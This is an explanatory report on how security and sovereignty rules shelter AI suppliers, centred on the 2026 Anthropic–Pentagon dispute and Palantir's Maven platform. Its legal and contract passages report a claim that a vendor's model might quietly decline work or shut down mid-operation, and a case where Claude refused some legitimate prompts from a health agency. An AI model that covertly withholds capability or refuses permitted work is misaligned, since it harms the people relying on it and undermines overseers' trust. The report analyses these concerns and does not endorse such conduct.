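# Government and Sovereign Demand as Protection from Competition for AI Suppliers

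## How security and sovereignty rules limit which AI suppliers can compete

Governments, armed forces and some large companies buy artificial intelligence under conditions that ordinary customers do not set. They may require that the supplier be a domestic company, that the data stay in the country, or that the software run on computers with no outside connection. Politicians and salespeople often call this sovereign AI, meaning AI over which a state, or a buyer under its law, keeps a chosen degree of control. Depending on the speaker, that can mean control over the data centre, the company that owns it, or the model itself.

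Each security or sovereignty rule a buyer sets leaves fewer suppliers able to bid. A protected segment is the part of a market where these rules bar or handicap some suppliers. AI companies have a strong motive to seek one because the rest of their market is unusually hard to defend against competitors.

### A costly product with a short life

These companies sell access to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that customers can adapt to many tasks. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe pre-training, the long computing run that creates the model, as a large fixed cost that the developer pays before the first sale. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the finished model for one more customer costs little by comparison. They cite an estimate of $130 million for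 the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. When they wrote the paper, OpenAI charged one dollar for 100,000 tokens (syllable-sized pieces of text) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to its computing cost.

Once several firms have trained comparable models, each has a reason to undercut the others, because the training money is already spent and any price above running cost brings in something. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods cut prices until they reach the cost of producing one more unit. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of November 2024 was close to it. On a leaderboard where users vote between two answers, the top model had only a 55.3% chance of beating the second and a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and Meta was giving its Llama models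 away.

At those prices nobody earns back the training. A line of arithmetic shows where that leads. Let F be what a firm must spend each year to keep a competitive model, c the running cost per unit, p the price and Q the units that all customers buy. The market can then support at most

N = (p − c) × Q / F

firms. Take invented figures: if customers' payments leave $30 billion a year above running costs and F is $5 billion, six firms can break even. If F triples while the surplus only doubles, there is room for four. The others sell up or quit, and the survivors, with fewer rivals to undercut them, can raise p. So the price war and the later concentration (a few suppliers holding most of a market's sales) have the same cause. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which went through years of losses and then a shake-out that left a few firms earning monopoly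 profits. With spending on computing for frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given time) growing about threefold a year, they saw a growing force towards natural monopoly. They also saw a market that might grow just as fast, and did not say which would win.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) was written when no other model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. By the time of its 2024 revision, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had gone from its founding to third place in 17 months. Such rapid change is a reason to be cautious about forecasting competition among AI suppliers.

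Two years on, the cost of staying in the market is far higher. *The finances of AI*, a running series from the research group Epoch AI, puts the compute and infrastructure costs of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Some of that money goes to serving customers, so it is not all fixed cost. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025 to training. Serving one more user is cheap only for a firm that already has the chips, and scale has not yet made Anthropic financially secure. It took in $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, ties to computing capacity rented at short notice.

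Prices kept falling, but unevenly. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, then cut both prices by 80% on July 30. On OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, Luna at the old price would have compared poorly with a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. But OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same $5 and $30 as its predecessor, and Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5 close to Sol. The sharpest cut was to a model a step below the frontier, where there are many substitutes. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, expects the price war to hurt margins while raising demand. In the formula above, that means a smaller p − c and a larger Q, so it is hard to say how many firms will last.

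Many of the substitutes are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* range from three months in October 2025 to six or seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. The UK's AI safety institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert expects open models to always be catching up, but cautions in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single figure doesn't show which abilities lag. This matters for security agencies because the gap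 looks wider than average in cyber work.

None of this has produced a single winner so far. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic was ahead in June, with a lead that "could be fleeting", and considered a winner-take-all market unlikely. The main reason to doubt that forecast is what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better in-house models builds the next one faster and so pulls away. Anthropic seems to be counting on this loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models start improving their own successors.

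Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a firm can hardly hold a market with a fixed level of capability, and must keep improving its models or sell other products or services with them. A buyer's security and sovereignty rules can also protect a supplier by excluding better or cheaper models.

### The ways a buyer's rules narrow the field

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work for the US government. Officials withhold that clearance from a firm under foreign ownership, control or influence until the firm insulates the classified work from its foreign owners, for instance by transferring the owners' voting rights to American proxies who hold security clearances.

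A supplier can also be ruled out because of the laws it is subject to, wherever its computers are. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of March 2018, which followed a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, an appeals court sided with the company in 2016, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Because the test is control, a European subsidiary of an American company does not clearly escape the Act. A European company with enough business in the United States can also fall under it.

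The Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe suggests. It gives American officials no standing access to foreign servers. Investigators still need legal process, which for the content of messages ordinarily means a judge's warrant. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's special procedure for doing so covers only foreign customers whose country has an executive agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The Act also does not require providers to decrypt data, so a customer has real protection if it alone holds the keys to its stored files. That protection is weaker when the customer uses AI, because a model ordinarily needs readable text to work on.

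Besides requiring disclosure, a supplier's home government can restrict what the supplier sells abroad. In June 2026, the US government put an export control on Fable, an Anthropic model. Amazon researchers had gotten the model to reveal software vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

Rules on where data is kept are easier to satisfy for companies with money. The US Defense Department, for example, requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or its territories unless a contracting officer agrees otherwise. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), meet such rules abroad by building data centers locally, while a small lab has to rent space from a company that has done so.

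Security authorisation also limits competition. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed a vetting programme called FedRAMP, and the Defense Department adds its own levels, including Impact Level 6 for information classified as secret. In principle any American firm may apply, but the paperwork, audits and separate infrastructure cost much the same for a small firm as for a large one, so the cost per sale is highest for small firms.

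AI suppliers have more trouble finding staff with security clearances than getting security certificates. The United States grants full clearances only to its own citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers AI labs depend on.

Some buyers go further and require an air-gapped system, one physically or logically cut off from outside networks. Microsoft installed a GPT-4 model in such an environment for US intelligence agencies in 2024. A developer that sells only through its own online service cannot bid for these contracts, and one that does bid must hand over a copy of the model and can no longer see how the customer uses it. Open-weight models suit these buyers well because anyone with the right hardware and clearances can install them without the developer's help.

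A supplier's own terms of use can also shut it out of government contracts. Developers forbid certain uses of their models, and a defence ministry may refuse a supplier that reserves the right to do so. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the risk factors for its investors.

Last, a government may simply prefer domestic suppliers. In 2025 South Korea picked five teams, all led by Korean companies, to build a national foundation model.

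Security rules tend to favour large suppliers, while sovereignty rules tend to favour local ones. An American hyperscaler can afford to meet requirements for local data storage, certification and air-gapped systems, but it can still be excluded because of its ownership or because it is subject to the CLOUD Act. A small domestic lab meets the nationality requirement automatically but may never be able to afford certification. A government that imposes both kinds of rule may have almost no eligible suppliers, which is one reason for partnerships in which a local company operates an American company's technology. Europe has a long-running dispute over how far its certificates for cloud services should exclude foreign-owned providers.

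### Barriers, switching costs and subsidy

People who say that a government "protects" an AI company may mean that its rules keep rivals from bidding, that switching suppliers would be too much trouble for the government, or that public money keeps the company in business. These kinds of protection last for different lengths of time.

An entry barrier lasts only until the rule behind it ends or a rival meets the rule's requirements, for example by getting its own authorisation.

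Switching costs, which start to matter after the sale, are the money, time and function a buyer loses by changing supplier. A buyer is locked in when these costs are so high that it stays with a supplier it would not choose afresh. They can be low for a bare model, since a program that sends text to one model can often send it to another, and Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to lower them further. They rise as staff build more around the model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months and says switching costs do not decay in this way. Switching is harder for buyers covered by security or sovereignty rules, because a replacement must pass the same security checks and staff must test it again on work that outsiders may not see. A rule that first kept rivals out can therefore become a switching cost,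 and the supplier may keep the customer even after rivals qualify.

State money can protect a supplier without a rule or an installed system. Grants, equity, free computing time or a contract far above the value of the work can keep a supplier in business even if no customer would choose its model. South Korea's programme combines preference with subsidy, since the chosen teams also receive access to state-funded chips. The three kinds of protection can be told apart by asking which loss would send the customer elsewhere, that of the rule, the installed system or the money.

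### Protecting a country's suppliers and protecting one supplier

Much of the argument about sovereign AI conflates two kinds of protection. A state can protect its domestic companies as a group from foreign competitors, or it can protect one company from all competitors. A rule that admits only domestic firms does the first. If five capable firms qualify, they may still compete hard on price, and the buyer loses only access to any better foreign models it has excluded. If only one firm qualifies, the same rule gives that firm a monopoly without naming it, whereas an exclusive contract does so explicitly.

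Protecting a group of suppliers from outside competition does not make them rich. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, yet China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what those two American companies do, according to Epoch AI's series on finances. Low revenue is a problem because F, the cost of keeping a competitive model, does not fall when the market is smaller. A company that relies on one country's ministries for its revenue must find customers elsewhere, accept a weaker model, build on someone else's open weights or ask the state to pay.

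### Why companies ask for the same things

Some companies also buy this way. An aircraft maker holds design data that competitors and foreign governments would like to have, and American arms-export rules treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign person as an export. Firms with defence contracts must also meet some of the state's own security conditions. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology. An electricity company has to keep the grid running even if a supplier, or the supplier's government, switches a service off.

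Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep their data in-house. Korinek and Vipra expect them to get the most from a model by fine-tuning it on their own records of production plans, machinery and product quality. Those are the records manufacturers least want on someone else's servers.

Companies can switch AI suppliers more easily than ministries can. Outside regulated work, no law stops an aircraft maker from using the best foreign model, and it faces cost pressure every quarter. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers at a September 2026 conference credited open models and price cuts with containing their AI bills. A supplier that sells these customers control over their AI has to keep showing that the control is worth the difference in price and quality.

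## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the US classified networks

The US Defense Department does its secret work on computer networks of its own, and few AI companies have managed to sell anything for use on them. Until February 2026 Anthropic had this market almost to itself. The department then cut the company off in a quarrel over contract terms, and on May 1 it announced agreements with eight others. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, as do the court papers in the case.)

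### Getting a model onto a classified network

The department grades cloud services by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, such as export-restricted designs. The department's public guide stops at Level 6, for secret information, but officials also use "Impact Level 7" for more closely guarded systems.

To reach Level 6, a cloud provider must build a separate service that shares no hardware with unclassified customers, connects to the department's secret network instead of the public internet, and is run only by people with security clearances. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the department's networks, examines the service and issues a provisional authorisation. Each office that wants to use the service must then accept the risk itself by signing an authority to operate. Work above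 secret requires higher clearances and more isolated buildings and machines.

An AI developer can avoid most of the construction by installing its model in a cloud that already has the authorisation. It still needs a facility clearance and cleared engineers if its own staff will handle classified material, and every new version of the model must pass the buyer's tests.

### How Claude came to be alone there

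Anthropic took the shorter route of supplying its model to partners that already had infrastructure for secret data. In November 2024 it announced with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the US military uses widely, that its Claude models would run in Palantir's Level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud.

Anthropic's own clearance took longer. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, national-security users could access Claude Gov, a set of models made for them, through partner platforms. In June 2025, Claude was also authorised for Level 4 and 5 work.

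A month later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the department's needs, some of them tuned on the department's own data. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer, so the contract did not set Anthropic apart. It was also small for the company. Paid in full, it would have come to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

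Anthropic's advantage was that Claude already worked on classified networks while its rivals' models were mostly still on unclassified ones. Claude had no real competitor in the Defense Department's own classified work, but intelligence agencies already had Microsoft's isolated GPT-4, so the frequent description of Claude as the only frontier model on classified networks is slightly too strong. Anthropic was alone in this position for about 15 months because it was the first company through a slow approval process, not because any rule reserved the position for it.

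### The quarrel over two limits

Anthropic sold Claude to the military under a looser usage policy than its commercial one. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform for its staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote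 existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract. The department had until then been negotiating the clause with one supplier, and the order made it a condition for any company selling AI to the department.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. The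 judge in California later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the label treated it as a danger. The threats were more consistent as bargaining moves, because the department didn't yet have many other vendors for classified work and so had to either replace Anthropic or commandeer it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letters, dated March 3, relied on two statutes and covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law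 firm Mayer Brown (2026).

How quickly the agencies complied is a rough measure of how much they depended on Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days and required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which the Pentagon had just called a security risk. Some of the difference may reflect how little the civilian agencies had used Claude. But the Pentagon clearly had more work to do to remove Claude, because it used Claude inside software that others had built around it.

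The order also affected contractors. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another company's model, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The several billion dollars is at least twenty times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the estimate in the California case. On that evidence, most of the revenue Anthropic stood to lose came from other companies that sold to the Pentagon or took its judgement seriously.

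### Who may set limits on military use

The government argued that a military that plans operations around a tool cannot let the tool's maker decide, case by case, which operations it may serve. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander who heard the story could fairly wonder whether Anthropic would object to the next one.

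The government's lawyers also argued that a developer can restrict a model through training, without access to the running system. It could deliver a new version that quietly declines certain work, and the buyer might not notice in testing. Two of the three appeal judges took this worry seriously at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Something similar but milder had happened in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate prompts. The refusals were unintended, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

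Anthropic answered that it had nothing to withdraw, because once it delivered a model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before anyone used it. The two prohibitions were only contract terms, and they were already in place when the department granted the company its clearance and praised the product. If the department now disliked them, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Barring every military contractor from any business with Anthropic went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. Anthropic concluded that the government was punishing it for its contract terms and for defending them in public.

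The record supports Anthropic in the dispute over an off switch for Claude. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates in his next declaration, and the government later said that access to a running model was not its real concern. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

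The government has a better case about future versions of the model. Anthropic could decline to deliver the next one, and a model that nobody replaces falls behind within months. Any buyer with one supplier faces that risk, even if the supplier has no ill will. The usual remedy is to have several suppliers, which the department could arrange without accusing anyone of sabotage. An early analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, granted that Claude raised real questions of vendor reliability but concluded that the designation went beyond the statute.

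The contract dispute reflects a disagreement about who should decide how a military may use AI. The case for the state is that elected officials and the law should decide. A company's terms of service can change with its management, and terms differ between suppliers, so a military that uses models from several companies might face several sets of rules. But the developer knows better than the buyer where its product fails, and surveillance law predates tools that can assemble scattered records about millions of people. A company can also reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe.

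Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on the principle than their rhetoric suggested. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies, and the California judge found that the department was free to choose another supplier. The two courts gave opposite answers on the main question, which is whether the state may only choose another supplier when a seller keeps two exclusions in its contract, or may also act against that seller as a threat.

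### One company, two statutes, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges to actions under one of them.

The law at issue in California, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before acting, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

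The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law before the D.C. Circuit, covers acts by "any person", while the older law covers acts by "an adversary". Its list of those acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply before exclusion, but an agency can act first if it finds an urgent national-security need, as the Pentagon did.

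On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the section 3252 label, the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors while the case went on. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other label, the one under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict, and sided with the department. Because that label remained in force throughout, the California injunction never got Anthropic back into Pentagon contracts.

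Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She read section 3252 as concerning covert acts and hacks, and found that Anthropic did not fit its definition because the company had stated its position openly. The department had also broken its own rules, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, made the assessment instead. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no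 final action.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow. On that reading, a supplier's motives don't matter. A company that restricts what its product may do is manipulating it and denying a use of it, even if it does so openly.

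Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Using the same methods of interpretation and the law's history, she concluded that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She added that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable would certainly be a supply-chain risk. Next to "sabotage" and "maliciously", "manipulate" looks like a word for hostile acts. A defender of the majority could reply that "maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, and that Congress chose "any person" when it already had a law about adversaries.

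The wording explains only part of the split. On largely the same events, Lin upheld Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its views, while the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim. The courts differed in how far they were willing to question a national-security judgement. The D.C. majority said that such assessments call for "more deference". Lin accepted that they deserve deference but held that the timing, the social media posts and the continuing negotiations showed the stated reasons to be a pretext. Her case was also broader, covering the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

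The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases on which to base a forecast.

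### Eight suppliers in place of one

Rivals quickly moved to replace Anthropic. Musk's xAI agreed that its Grok model would carry no restrictions. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement the day after the designation and published limits that resembled Anthropic's. But another Lawfare article showed that OpenAI's contract language was weaker. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. The department could not have changed Anthropic's prohibitions without the company's consent.

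On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for lawful operational use. It had also cut the time needed to bring a new supplier onto those networks from 18 months or more to under three months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from shorter queues and how much from lighter checks. The delay had been Anthropic's main protection from competitors, but the department controlled its length, and being first may now give a supplier a lead of only three months.

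The department could have shortened the approval process in 2025 but did so only when relying on one supplier became a problem, which suggests that it had not seen slow approval as giving a supplier power over it. It still needed Anthropic, though. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model as part of a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

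Eight companies sounds like plenty of competition, but they do not all sell the same thing.

| Company | What it mainly brings | A frontier model of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok models, since its merger with xAI in February 2026 | Yes |
| Reflection | Open-weight models from a young American start-up | Unproven |
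| Nvidia | Chips and software, with some open-weight models | No |
| Microsoft | Cloud, including OpenAI's models | Relies mainly on OpenAI |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud, including other companies' models | Relies mainly on others |
| Oracle | Cloud | No |

An officer who wants the most capable model for a classified task can choose among three developers. Microsoft doesn't add a fourth, since a GPT model costs OpenAI the same to train whether the department gets it directly or through Microsoft. Nvidia supplies chips for nearly everyone else's service. Reflection could matter more than its size suggests, because the department could keep running its open-weight models even if the company failed.

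The cloud companies compete to host the models, which helps the model developers as well as the department. With several hosts available, no single one can shut out a developer that lacks its own classified data centre, or dictate hosting prices. The department has also gone from one frontier developer to three, which can undercut one another, and it can now lose any one of them without losing classified AI altogether. Whether it will move work between them depends on switching costs, which shorter approval times reduce but do not remove.

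The eight also compete little, if at all, on the terms of use. Since January the department has refused AI contracts without the "any lawful use" provision, so a company that insists on firm limits cannot bid. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has asked the department about the terms the new suppliers accepted. The answers matter for competition as well as ethics. If the companies negotiated different safeguards, then Anthropic lost its place over particular wording, and perhaps over having argued in public. If they all signed the same clause, the department has made the security barrier much lower but added a contractual one. A developer that wanted to keep Anthropic's two prohibitions could now get through the security process in three months and still be unable to get a contract.

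## Palantir's position between the US military and the models

Palantir was already on the Pentagon's classified networks when the Pentagon admitted eight other companies on May 1. Analysts often reached Claude through Palantir's software, so after the order to remove Claude, Palantir lost a supplier but kept its customer. The months that followed are the best evidence so far of how hard it is for a military to change its AI model, and they allow a rough comparison with how hard it would be to change the software around the model.

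### What Palantir sells

Large organisations keep their records in incompatible systems. An army may list its vehicles in one database, their repairs in another and the soldiers who can drive them in a third, with different names and formats in each. Palantir connects these sources and builds a common model of their data, which it calls an ontology. The ontology defines the things the organisation deals with (such as a vehicle, a unit or a target), how they relate, who may see each of them and what users may do with them. Maps, forms and alerts use the ontology.

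Language models connect to Palantir's software through a component called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how commercial customers choose from a catalogue of models by several makers. Claude was the only frontier model Palantir could offer on classified networks. A model receives material from the customer's records and returns a summary, an answer or a suggested next step. The records and their permissions stay in the platform.

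According to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, governments supplied 53.7% of Palantir's $4.48 billion revenue in 2025, or about $2.4 billion. This share includes civilian agencies and foreign states as well as the US military. It peaked at 58.2% in 2021 and has fallen since because sales to businesses have grown faster than sales to governments. Dubach puts Anthropic's government share at 2%.

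### A contract with a $10 billion ceiling

On July 31, 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) announced an enterprise agreement with Palantir that can last up to ten years. The agreement combined 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones, including some in which Palantir had been another company's subcontractor, into a single contract.

The Army's agreement with Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion, the most that the Army and other defence agencies may order before they need a new contract, but it doesn't commit them to spending the money. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025) describes a catalogue with fixed unit prices, from which each programme orders what it can pay for out of its own budget. Spread evenly over ten years, the full ceiling would bring in $1 billion a year, a little over a fifth of Palantir's 2025 revenue. HigherGov, a database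 of federal contracts, showed about $13.8 million committed by May 2026, or 0.14% of the ceiling. That figure probably understates Palantir's military business, because public data on defence contracts runs about three months late and the company has other military contracts, including Maven.

Even a ceiling with no spending committed under it gives Palantir some protection. An Army office that wants its software can write an order against agreed prices. An office that prefers a competitor must first run a procurement or find another contract to buy through, and busy people tend to take the easier route. HigherGov lists the award as sole source, with one bid. That is reasonable, since nobody else can license Palantir's products on better terms than Palantir, but it means that the Army never held a contest between Palantir and its rivals for the whole bundle. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir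 Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) notes that four months before the award, the Army dropped a planned $10 billion procurement for software development. The Palantir ceiling is the same size, but hiring developers and licensing a finished product are different purchases, so one may not have replaced the other.

The advantage would shrink if competitors got similar agreements. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, promised "many" of them in Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

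### How Maven spread

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to soldiers. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. When Google left, little depended on the project yet.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map, where computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. An officer can compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the speed of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion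 of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because exercises are more orderly than wars, but the gap is very large.

A 2024 contract extended Palantir's Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September the Pentagon counted over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but officials did not explain how often someone must log in to count as a user. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to Dubach, the Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion and runs through 2029.

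Maven is also now used for more than targeting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting among its uses, and says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Palantir is winning other Army work too. In September the Army awarded it $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management, according to Terrill's *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026). Smith's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (2026) reports that the two companies won the orders that same month for TITAN, an Army system that handles sensor and targeting data.

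On March 9, ten days after President Trump ordered federal agencies off Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a program of record, meaning a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget. He wanted "stable funding" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon made this long-term commitment to one platform in the same month that it was having difficulty because it depended on one model.

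### What it would cost to leave the platform

In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding Maven from 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. Each source had to be translated into the common data model. The government can take its raw data elsewhere, but a new supplier would have to redo much of the translation.

Replacing the platform would also require over 100,000 users to learn a different system, and expert users would lose shortcuts they had worked out. Users also build AI assistants and small functions on the platform with Palantir's no-code tools, and other companies connect their own products to it. All of these would need rebuilding and testing, and the replacement would need new security approvals. Stanley says the path from announcing a requirement to getting authority to operate can still take 18 months. If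 the older systems have been switched off, the military would have nothing to go back to until the replacement works reliably.

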